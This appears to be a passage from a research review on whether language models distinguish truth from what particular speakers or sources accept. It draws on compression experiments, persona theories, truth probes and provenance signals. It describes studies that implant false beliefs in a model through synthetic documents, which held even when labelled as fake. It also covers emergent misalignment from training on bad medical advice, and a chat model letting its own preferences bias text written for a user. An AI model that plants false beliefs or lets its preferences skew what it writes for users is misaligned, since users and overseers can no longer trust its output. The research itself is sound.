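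Li and colleagues observed all of this in fine-tuning. They did not manipulate a model's original training data, which would have been very expensive, so their explanation of where the preference for formal text first came from is an inference. They also warn that results from synthetic biographies may not carry over to real text.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) adapted the biographies to study what happens inside a model that has learned both versions. They trained one copy of each model on biographies of 2,000 people, with contradictions for 1,000 of them, and another copy on biographies of the same people with the contradictions removed. Then they decoded a prediction from the hidden state at every layer, as if that layer were the last. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more confident until layer 40. After that, the copy trained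 on contradictions became less certain, while the other kept converging on its answer. Three other models showed the same pattern.

The late uncertainty suggests that the model kept both versions and that they competed near the end of the computation. If so, an outnumbered claim may be absent from the answer but still present in the model. Pham and colleagues also tried to change the answer by copying the output of an attention layer (which mixes in information from other tokens) from the clean model into the conflicted one. In OPT-2.7B, this flipped the answer in up to 66.5% of the synthetic cases but only 30.3% of cases built on real-world facts. The rate was lower for real-world facts in all four models, which is a reason for caution about results from invented biographies.

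### Why scattered errors cost more

Li and colleagues showed that agreement matters but did not explain why truth should have any advantage when right and wrong versions are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, proposes an explanation based on data compression. Training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text, because the model's prediction error in bits is also the length of the compressed text. A true rule describes many cases in little space, while errors that have nothing in common must each be stored separately. But errors that all follow one false rule take no more space than the truth.

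An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A corpus contains 1,000 solved problems, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The wrong answers follow no rule in one version of the corpus, while in the other they all follow one of Krestnikov's rules, a × b = a × (b − 1), which makes 10 × 5 equal 40. Each problem has 16 plausible answers, so writing one out takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Stating a rule takes 50 bits once, and the answers that follow it then don't have to be written out. One more bit per problem records whether its answer is right or wrong.

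| What the model has learned | Bits, scattered errors | Bits, one coherent error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| The true rule | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| The false rule | no such rule | 3,050 |
| Both rules | no such rule | 1,100 |

With the true rule alone, the total is 50 + 1,000 + 500 × 4 = 3,050 bits, of which 2,000 encode the errors. If the errors are scattered, those 2,000 bits can't be reduced, and every new error adds more. If the errors follow a single rule, the model can learn that rule, which adds 50 bits and removes all 2,000.

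A model with room for only one rule would learn the true one from the scattered corpus, which contains no other rule. From the coherent corpus, which contains both a true and a false rule, it would learn whichever is more common. Suppose 80% of the answers follow the false rule. Recording which answers are right then takes only 0.72 bits per problem, because the outcome is easier to guess. The total is 50 + 722 + 200 × 4 = 1,572 bits if the model learns just the false rule, and 3,972 bits if it learns just the true one.

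The example also shows a weakness in the argument. A model that compressed the scattered corpus perfectly would still give the true answer to a new problem a probability of only 50%, because half the answers in the corpus are wrong. A model can give true answers a higher probability than their frequency in the corpus only if its compression is imperfect in a way that helps, for instance because it lacks the capacity to store the errors. Krestnikov presents the argument as a heuristic for an idealised learner rather than a theorem about real ones.

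### The experiments and their correction

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on worked solutions to problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. The models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, with later runs at 1.12 to 3.08 billion. In some corpora, each wrong solution contained its own random error, while in others, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule. The standard corpus had right solutions to some problems and wrong solutions to others. A harder version included both right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

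An early version of the paper scored the models by pair accuracy, or how often a model gave the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one. The smallest model scored 83.1% with equal numbers of correct and randomly wrong solutions, and 66.7% when nine in ten solutions were wrong. This looked like a strong preference for truth, even when wrong solutions far outnumbered correct ones.

Most of this effect was an artefact of comparing the correct answer with one error at a time. Suppose a model copies the frequencies in its training data, giving 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten different errors. The correct answer beats every individual error, so pair accuracy is 100%, even though the model gives truth and error equal weight overall. Splitting the errors in this way can also explain another early result. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, chosen at random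 for each problem, pair accuracy rose from 46.6% to 77.6%, and with ten rules it reached 88.3%. The later version treats these runs as a negative control and no longer as evidence for compression.

The corrected measure compares the probability of the correct answer with the total probability of all possible errors. On the corpus with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a probability of 59.0%, compared with the 50% expected from frequency alone. Krestnikov now claims the effect only for models of at least that size, and says the uncorrected scores overstated it by a factor of three to four. The effect also appeared in the larger models after less than half of one pass through their training data.

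A model can also give correct answers more probability than their frequency alone would produce, yet still give most of the probability to errors. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 36.1%, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone. This figure comes from only two training runs.

The artefact matters less for a user who gets a single answer than it does for the theory. If errors are scattered, the correct answer can be the most likely one even when the model has no overall preference for truth. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write out solutions, those trained with random errors factored expressions correctly 70.4% of the time, compared with 38.3% for those trained with a coherent false rule.

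The result for coherent errors survives the correction, because each problem then has only one wrong solution and there is nothing to split. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, pair accuracy stayed between 47.2% and 52.6% from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. When the false rule was more common, the smallest model followed it:

| Share of training solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the model preferred the correct solution |
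|---|---|
| 50% | 47.2% |
| 60% | 27.8% |
| 70% | 14.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% |

There is less evidence from ordinary prose. Krestnikov swapped names and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs, and models trained on a mix of original and consistently altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals. The results for random swaps are unusable because the corrected measure could not detect a preference even where one must exist. A model trained only on unaltered paragraphs should have scored near 100% on that measure, but it scored under 6%.

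The central question therefore remains open. When errors are scattered, the larger models favour correct solutions slightly more than their frequency would predict. Krestnikov now offers compression as an interpretation of this result and does not claim to have measured it as the cause. The paper also leaves open whether anything similar happens with entrenched misconceptions in real text, and lists evidence-based medicine against homeopathy among the comparisons still to be made.

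### Folk beliefs as coherent errors

Many folk beliefs are much more like the false multiplication rule than like random slips. Nearly everyone who is wrong about knuckle cracking makes the same mistake, which is to say that it causes arthritis. Parents, jokes and magazine columns repeat the claim in different words, which gives a model many examples of a short, predictable pattern.

Favoring claims that agree with other text would help a model discard misremembered dates and garbled figures, because those errors rarely match each other, but it would not filter out a popular misconception, which many texts repeat. Favoring formal text might help if the correction appears mainly in medical writing. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, formal text had only a modest advantage, which disappeared once other text stopped supporting it.

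The same mechanism lags when experts change their minds. *Open Problems* cites Britain's prime minister, who is Boris Johnson in text collected in 2020 and Rishi Sunak in text from 2022. Medical advice changes too, and for some time after a revision, most of the formal, well-edited text on the subject will still state the old position.

Much larger models can also learn coherent falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents were written as academic papers, news articles, textbooks and so on, and described in detail a world where the claim was true. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F also used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. For most kinds of claim, telling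 the model that it had been trained on something false and asking it to reason from first principles lowered its acceptance only slightly.

The models applied the false claims more widely after training on diverse documents than after training on paraphrases of a single description. A folk belief that appears in family advice, comedy and advertising has the same kind of variety, although no one wrote those texts to convince a language model.

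### Whether other text corrects them

Defenders of a truth signal can reply that expert claims are connected to far more of the training data than folk beliefs are. If cracking knuckles caused arthritis, X-ray surveys should show more arthritis among people who crack them, and accounts of how cartilage wears away should mention the habit. A model may need little capacity to store a false claim by itself, but much more to reconcile it with everything related to it. Krestnikov also raises this possibility, noting that scientific knowledge is much more densely connected than the test problems.

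In the simplest test, Krestnikov added observations that contradicted the false rule, such as a count of 50 items after the rule had predicted 40, but pair accuracy stayed at about 49%. The contradictions didn't help because they were predictable. The false rule was always off by the first number in the multiplication, so the model could learn the discrepancy as one more regularity.

A stricter test worked better, in which each solution ended with a check, such as dividing the result to recover the original number. Correct solutions always passed, while those that used the false rule left a remainder that varied between problems and was hard to predict. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 44.3% when Krestnikov removed the checks. It did so in 95.8% of pairs where the check reversed simple arithmetic, but in only 34.8% of those about tangent lines,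 where approximation errors masked the mistake. Pair accuracy, the experiment's only measure, was lower in the larger models. Krestnikov does not interpret this decline because pair accuracy overstates the effect most in small models.

Slocum and colleagues studied a realistic model and sorted their false claims by how badly they conflicted with existing knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic science or history, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, took hold less firmly. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Linear probes also distinguished the hidden states for such claims from those for genuine knowledge, though truth probes can be brittle.

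This fits the reply, since the correct law of gravity is connected to a great deal of other physics. But textbooks also repeat the law constantly, so repetition could explain the resistance equally well. Other factors also affect what a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks facts through pretraining, found that models forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times within a stretch of training and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. The timing of a fact's appearance and the names used for its subject may explain some of this. Connections between facts may also matter, but the result doesn't show that they do.

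The reply is most convincing for beliefs that contradict a whole science, such as a flat Earth. It is weaker for the knuckle claim, which contradicts a handful of surveys and little else that a model is likely to have read. Among Slocum and colleagues' test claims, the one most like the knuckle claim is probably one of the "subtle" falsehoods, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Models trained on such claims typically failed to find the error even when asked to look for one.

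## The case that models track what each kind of speaker would say

A language model is trained to predict text by doctors, forum users and scholars who died centuries ago. When a worried parent writes about knuckle cracking, a warning about arthritis is a good guess at what comes next, regardless of what the surveys found. A model could make such predictions by learning what each kind of speaker believes. It would then have no general tendency to favor the doctor's version, unlike a model that had learned to treat medical sources as reliable.

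On this view, a prediction is an average over possible speakers, weighted by how likely each one is to be writing:

P(next words | text) = Σ P(speaker | text) × P(next words | speaker, text)

Suppose a parent would blame knuckle cracking for arthritis 90% of the time and a doctor 5% of the time. If the text so far is 80% likely to come from a parent and 20% from a doctor, the probability that it makes this claim next is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. If the writer then mentions "my patients" and a doctor becomes 95% likely, the probability drops to 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.09. The model's likely answer reverses because the likely speaker has changed, even though the text has added no evidence about knuckle cracking.

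Truth does not appear in the formula, but representing it could still help a model. Doctors, nurses, textbooks and encyclopedias agree on most medical questions, so a model could save capacity by storing their shared answer once and recording which communities disagree with it. A model might therefore represent only what speakers accept, or it might also have a separate representation of what is true.

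### From authors to personas

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model infers the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author, and that these inferences affect what it generates next. In one of his examples, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt called Pat a physicist, a version of GPT-3 had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect, distinguishing a novice's expectation from the physics within a few sentences.

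Andreas's main demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors accept a set of propositions A, a third accept a different set B, and a third accept both, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author accepts. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the model from the average hidden state for A articles, it generated A propositions 89% of the time.

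Simple arithmetic suggests that the 98% is close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose that A and B are the same size and don't overlap, and that each proposition is one token. An A author is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to write five propositions from A as someone who accepts both sets is, so a text with five such propositions has an A author with probability 32/33, or 97%. Over all articles, even a perfect reasoner would identify the author only about 98% of the time, so the hidden state apparently held nearly all the information in the text about its author.

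Nothing in the articles indicated which propositions were true. Andreas argues that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote a model's training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition. In his view, beliefs exist only for the individual speakers that the model represents in context.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) reach a similar position by comparing chatbots to players of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot that has to regenerate its final answer will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, so it never committed to one. They suggest that a model likewise maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They conclude that a model has no authentic voice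 of its own behind the characters. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the model itself sides with the doctor or the parent. But they take no position on whether a model represents its characters internally, so their account doesn't predict what a probe would find.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on both papers in *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They propose that models learn many personas from ordinary text and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formal version, they treat each later training example as evidence about the Assistant, which raises the probability of characters who would give the answer in that example and lowers the probability of the rest. This would explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names may also claim that the United States has 38 states, since someone who uses the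 old names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century.

A folk belief could spread in the same way, because a character who recommends one false home remedy probably believes in others. Consistent with this, Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Alpaca on untruthful answers made it less truthful on a separate set of misconceptions.

Marks and colleagues also give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. A chatbot that gives the folk answer that knuckle cracking causes arthritis could be like either author. Its hidden states should contain the expert answer only if it is like the author who knows better.

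Models may not fully separate one speaker from another. In one test, a user offers a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. Asked to continue the user's text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before chat training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected the text it wrote for the user, and its beliefs might also affect what it writes for other speakers.

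None of these authors wrote specifically about folk belief, so applying their accounts to expert and lay knowledge is an inference. Andreas comes closest when he discusses the misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*. Presenting the answers as the work of a careful Professor Smith raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. This could happen if the model had learned what professors and conspiracy theorists accept, or if it had a general marker of truth and used it only when a truthful speaker seemed to be answering.

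### What groups of people think

Survey questions offer a more direct test of whether models represent what different people accept. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, probed models for the opinions of 22 demographic groups on a wide range of topics. The probes' estimates were 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs at matching people's answers. Information about the groups' opinions emerged rapidly in the middle layers, and the researchers traced the weaker outputs to the last step, which converts the final hidden state into token probabilities.

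They also found features in the models' attention layers that selectively encoded particular groups. Steering these features moved the models' answers closer to or further from a group's opinions. So the models encoded information about group opinions that could affect their answers, even when their ordinary answers did not reflect it. Some of the improvement may come from the probes, since fitting a probe to survey data can correct a consistent bias in how a model answers surveys.

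The equivalent for folk belief would be to read from one model the answers that rheumatologists and parents would each give about knuckle cracking. But many survey questions ask for opinions that are neither true nor false. To test whether a model distinguishes what a speaker accepts from what is true, researchers need claims that the speaker accepts but current knowledge rejects.

### Darwin and the aether

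Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, took such claims from history. Their 15 personas were ten real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they assembled 120 statements in each of several categories. One of Darwin's false beliefs is that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists of his time thought filled space.

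The table gives the four most relevant categories. The last column shows what each would look like for a parent who worries about knuckle cracking. These example statements were not part of the experiment.

| Category | True today? | Persona accepts it? | Equivalent for the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | no | yes | Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis |
| Era-false | no | no | Cracking your knuckles causes cataracts |
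| Era-true | yes | yes | Arthritis makes joints painful |
| Era-disbelieved | yes | no | Surveys haven't linked knuckle cracking to arthritis |

This is the closest available analogue to separating folk belief from truth because it compares the first two categories. Both contain only false statements on similar topics, so they are meant to differ mainly in whether the persona accepts them.

Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, then applied it to the hidden state at the end of each historical statement. They mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B, and repeated key parts with the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They put the models into character in four ways:

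- **Prompting:** a description of the persona's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- **Biographical facts:** up to 32 questions and answers about the persona's life, without a name.
- **Fine-tuning:** training on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character.
- **Character training:** a longer procedure that trains the model to prefer answers in keeping with a written account of the persona's worldview, then on self-descriptions in character.

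Judged only by Llama's answers, the first and third methods worked well. Llama answered questions about its identity in character 100% of the time after prompting and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. Even with 32 biographical facts, it did so only 50.4% of the time.

### A gap is not a movement towards truth

The experiment produced two measures that are easy to confuse. One is the gap between the two kinds of falsehood, which compares how far their truth scores moved when the model took on a persona:

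gap = (change in era-believed score) − (change in era-false score)

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 after prompting, +0.93 after fine-tuning, +0.46 with 32 biographical facts and +0.56 after character training. The gap was positive for all 15 personas under both prompting and fine-tuning.

The gap can be positive even when prompting makes the believed falsehoods look less true. At layer 30, prompting lowered the average score of era-believed statements by 0.91 and that of era-false statements by 1.88, so the gap is −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97.

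The other measure is how far fine-tuning moved the era-believed statements themselves, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They rose by only 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen. They ended at 0.43 on Llama, compared with 0.86 for truths that the personas also accepted.

The large gaps appear to be in the probe's raw units, so +0.93 doesn't mean a statement moved 93% of the way to true. The fine-tuning gap was +0.08 at layer 30 when Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled it using the original model's scores for era-true and era-false statements. They found no such gap at layer 56 when they refitted the probes to each fine-tuned model.

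The small direct change in truth scores matters more for folk belief. A model can speak fluently as Darwin while its truth scores for Darwin's mistakes hardly change. This is hard to explain if the model represents only what the current speaker accepts, and easier if it also represents something that stays the same across speakers.

The gap is harder to interpret. In Llama, 32 facts about the right persona produced a gap of +0.88 at layer 30, but facts about *other* personas produced +0.67, and neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica produced about +0.33. Much of the gap therefore didn't depend on the particular persona. In Qwen, only facts about the right persona produced a positive gap. When ordinary true and false statements were presented in Llama's chat format, the probe separated them with an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56 but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30, so the layer 30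 results are weaker evidence about truth.

### How firmly the models hold a role

The models' behaviour mostly agrees with the probes. Sturgeon and colleagues had each model assert a claim in character, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama models defended era-believed falsehoods 14.2% of the time, era-true statements 64.9% of the time and era-false statements 0.5% of the time. They often stayed in character while withdrawing a false belief.

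The same pattern was weaker across individual statements. The models defended about 7% of statements with truth scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so the truth score leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Character training had a deeper effect. After this training, Llama defended falsehoods that people of the era believed 62.3% of the time, and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Probes refitted to the trained models measured a gap of +0.201 on the scale from false to true. The original probe measured only +0.04, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to calibration.

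Training on bad medical advice changed the truth scores more than any of the historical personas did. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. In Llama, the scores of false claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by about 0.28 towards true, while those of ordinary false statements rose by 0.01. The scores of conspiracy theories, the category closest to folk belief, rose by 0.16 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen 2.5 14B, but only 0.02 in Qwen 3 8B. A model's separation of acceptance from truth can therefore persist when the model changes role but weaken under further training.

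### Acceptance and truth as directions

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested directly whether acceptance and truth are the same property inside the model. They fitted another linear probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, which it did with 95.2% accuracy. They then compared its weights, u, with those of the truth probe, v, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the invented knuckle example, the truth weights (2, 0) and the commonness weights (0, 4) have a cosine of 0. In the experiment, the cosine was −0.003, well within the roughly 0.023 that the researchers expected from two random directions.

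Nearly perpendicular directions are normal in a space with thousands of dimensions, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn that comparing directions there can mislead. The truth probe's scores are more convincing. They averaged +0.41 for era-true statements, −1.10 for era-believed statements and −0.97 for era-false statements. A probe that tracked how readily people of the period accepted a claim should have scored the believed falsehoods above the rejected ones, but this one scored them slightly lower.

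Present-day experts reject both kinds of falsehood, so these scores can't separate truth from expert endorsement either. The researchers also did not report steering along the acceptance direction, so it may encode information that the model doesn't use when it speaks as Darwin.

### Eras as stand-ins for lay communities

The acceptance probe could score well just by distinguishing old theories from invented facts, so it may have learned that simpler distinction instead of what a persona accepts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements, and a later Claude model audited them. The prompt for era-believed statements asked for superseded theories and mainstream misconceptions, while the prompt for era-false statements asked for fabricated events, factual errors and already debunked ideas. The labels also reflect Claude's judgment of what people in each period believed.

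Plausibility could also affect the gap. Before the models took on a persona, the two kinds of falsehood had similar truth scores, which counts against explaining the gap as a simple preference for plausible statements. But once a prompt has introduced Darwin, a claim about the aether becomes more likely to appear than a fabricated one. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe may partly track likelihood or coherence. If it does, a gap could appear without any change in what the model represents as true.

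Historical periods also differ from lay communities. The physicists who accepted the aether were the experts of their day, so part of the experiment compares old expertise with new. Parents and rheumatologists write at the same time and often use the same words, so a model has fewer clues about whose belief it is reading. Modern writing about the aether usually presents it as a discarded theory, whereas the knuckle claim often appears without a correction.

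## Whether a learned fact keeps a trace of its source

The same claim about knuckle cracking can appear in a medical journal and on a parenting forum, but the text around it will differ. A model processing the forum post can use the spelling, tone and neighbouring claims as clues to the source. A user who later asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis gives the model none of those clues, so any information it retains about the claim's source has to be in its weights.

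There is good evidence that text carries signs of its source, and that a model can recognise those signs in text it is reading. Neither implies that a fact recalled later still carries a mark of where the model learned it, and only such a mark would be provenance in memory. Similarly, a person can recognise a tabloid and still forget, a year later, that something they believe came from one.

### Signs of the source in text

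In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which dataset a passage came from. In one test, the passages came from six parts of an open training set: research papers, Wikipedia, computer code, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and two collections of general web pages. The model chose the right part 98.25% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. People could also tell some of these sources apart easily, since code looks nothing like an encyclopedia article.

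A harder test used three web collections, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, filtered in similar ways from the same crawl of the web. The classifier was still right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Text contains signs of its origin that people mostly miss. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the classifier was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%.

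To see what the signs consist of, Mansour and Heckel had another model rewrite the passages, then retrained the classifier on the rewritten versions.

| Passages from C4 and FineWeb | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the layout | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten without unnecessary formatting | 66.0% |

Layout reveals much about a text's source, but some signs of it remain after another model has changed both the wording and the formatting. A retelling of a journal article might likewise keep traces of the original. But C4 and FineWeb differ because of how engineers filtered web pages, which has little to do with expertise.

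These classifiers learned from labelled examples, so their success shows that the text contains enough information to sort it this way, but an ordinary model may not do so. Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia is better evidence that models recognise types of author without labels, because its articles had none.

Some signs of a text's source survive training. When models trained on a single collection generated text, a classifier fitted to the original collections could identify which one each model had learned from. But this trace is in the model's writing as a whole, not in any one fact. For example, a chatbot can repeat a forum's claim about arthritis in the style of an encyclopedia.

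### A record of when the model learned something

The best evidence that recalled facts carry a mark concerns when the model learned them. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, in six stages that each covered different people. As in the earlier experiments with random tags, an alias replaced every name, so the model couldn't draw on what it had already learned about these people. After the last stage, the researchers asked the model a new kind of question, such as what an alias meant, and recorded its hidden states.

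A linear probe distinguished aliases from the first and sixth stages with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers fitted it on 80% of the aliases and tested it on the rest, so memorising individual aliases could not explain the result. Probes for neighbouring stages were less accurate. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average hidden states of the six groups lay along a nearly straight line, in the order of training. The lines from four separate runs with different aliases were roughly parallel. The researchers suspect that this direction already existed in the original model, because directions created afresh by each fine-tuning run would have little reason to match.

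If recently learned aliases produce larger hidden states or more confident predictions, a probe like this could be detecting size or confidence instead of when an alias was learned. The researchers checked this in a two-stage version of the experiment. They took six statistics that describe the size and spread of the numbers in a hidden state, sorted the aliases into bins by all six at once, and kept equal numbers from each stage in every bin. A probe fitted on this balanced set cannot use those statistics to tell the stages apart, but it did about as well as one fitted on a random subset of the same size, except at two of the last ten token positions.

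Balancing the data on seven statistics of the model's output, including its confidence, affected the same two positions, but more strongly. The researchers also generated 20 continuations from each position and balanced the data on their confidence and variety. This lowered the probe's score by several percentage points at most positions. Confidence may account for a little of the signal, but most of it remains unexplained.

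A model fine-tuned in two stages can also learn to report which stage an alias came from. After extra training on this task, it answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases left out of that training. This shows that the model itself can access the information, but not that it does so in ordinary use, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that it does.

It is not entirely clear what this "timestamp" signal measures. When the researchers trained the model again on an earlier stage, that stage's aliases moved to the most recent end of the line, so the signal doesn't record first exposure. Training on one stage for three times as long pushed its aliases further in the same direction, so the amount of training also matters. Another 30 passes through all the data, shuffled together, reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63% but did not erase the order.

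A trace of when a fact was learned is not a record of its reliability. The probe worked even though no stage was more trustworthy than another, since all six contained the same kind of facts about the same kind of people. In ordinary training, journals and forums may both appear throughout, in which case knowing when a fact was learned doesn't help identify which of them supplied it. Recency doesn't establish reliability either, since recent material can be a revised medical guideline or a new rumour. Because the signal grows with the amount of training, a claim could also look "recent" just because many people repeat it.

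Expert and folk claims usually concern the same subject, and one variation of the experiment comes closer to that case. The researchers included every person in both training stages but asked different questions in each, then tested whether a probe could tell in which stage the model had seen a particular question. Accuracy fell to about 60%, and the signal disappeared after training on shuffled data. The model retained much less information about when it had seen a particular item about a person than about when it had seen the person. A journal and a forum both discuss knuckles and arthritis, so a trace of the source would have to be attached to the individual claim, where this experiment found the weakest trace.

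The earlier probes for the tag behind an alias, a more direct test of provenance, worked with only one of the two word orders.

### Training with the source attached

Developers can also put a source label, such as a web address, before each training document, a method called metadata conditioning. If these labels change what a model learns, then models can learn differently depending on the source. But the labels marked different things in different experiments, which affects what each experiment shows about reliability.

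Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured in bits how much knowledge a model can store. Models trained from scratch on invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

The researchers then diluted the training data. One-eighth of the tokens still came from the original biographies, which they call useful data. The rest came from "junk" biographies of another 100 million invented people, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training, but the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, that is a drop from roughly 100 million bits to 5 million.

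Placing one special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, which would bring the same model back to about 50 million bits. With 300 exposures per fact, the token eliminated a threefold loss. The training data contained no explanation of the token. Useful and junk biographies look alike, so without the token the model presumably had little basis for storing one kind over the other.

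This is strong evidence that a label can direct what a model stores, but the label here marked facts that recurred. All the people were fictional, so the useful biographies were no truer than the junk and differed only in that their facts came up again. When the researchers made the junk highly repetitive by cycling through just 1,000 people, it did no harm. Folk beliefs also recur constantly, so labelling a forum where people repeat the same false remedy might help a model learn the remedy just as well as labelling a medical reference work helps it learn the medicine.

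Real web pages are already labelled by their addresses. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training, then omitted it for the last 10% so that the finished model would work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding domain names reduced the data needed by a third.

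The score barely moved on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, going from 36.1% to 36.3%, but it rose from 35.2% to 38.5% on *TruthfulQA*, the set of questions about misconceptions. The *TruthfulQA* result is the most relevant to folk belief, but it comes from one training run per method, and with 817 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Training on more text and training on better-selected text both reached 37.8%, so addresses had no clear advantage over either method.

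Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents, which counts against the explanation that the model picks up each site's reputation from its name. They tested labels naming a document's topic, and also hashed addresses, which replace the site's name with a code but still show which pages belong together. Their conclusion fits the idea that models learn about sources from experience, since a model would need grouping to keep a separate record for each site. But pages from one site also share a style, a subject and an audience, and grouping would help a model learn those too.

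Models trained with addresses still respond to them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Gao and colleagues put an address before each question and gave no worked examples.

| Address before the question | Common-sense questions | Elementary science | Harder science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 |
| 4chan | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 |
| A trivia site | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 |

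The weights were the same in every row, so the model could have answered more questions correctly than it did under the 4chan address. Invented addresses, such as one that sounded like a quiz site, also raised the average over the ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%. An invented site has no record of accuracy, so the model must have responded to the words in its name. The same addresses hardly changed the scores of ordinary models.

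These associations run from source to text, so the model can use an address to predict what such a site would contain. To remember where a fact came from, it would need an association from the fact back to the source, and language models often learn an association in one direction without the other. One result does suggest that labels can become attached to what a model learns. A model trained without the final 10% of unlabelled text scored only 28.8% on the harder science questions when no address was present, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model. It may have needed the label to retrieve what it had learned, or unlabelled text may just have been an unfamiliar format.

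*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) trains a model to link facts to their sources. Every pretraining document gets an identifier, and a second stage trains the model to answer questions and cite the identifier of the document that supports each answer. The test uses documents that appeared in pretraining but not in the citation training, so a correct citation has to draw on what the model retained from pretraining. This directly tests whether the model retains the source of a fact, but only in a model deliberately trained to cite sources. An identifier also only names a document, and someone still has to judge whether the document is reliable.

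### Documents that announce they are false

If a model stored a claim together with the context in which the claim appeared, it should associate the claim with a warning at the top of the document. Mayne and colleagues' experiments on negation suggest that models often don't. Slocum and colleagues tested the same question with the synthetic documents they used to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B.

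Researchers began every document with a notice that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false claims and pointed out which parts were wrong, and a more conspicuous one labelled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan". All three reduced belief only in claims that contradicted basic science or history. The model came to believe more plausible falsehoods almost as much as it did without a notice.

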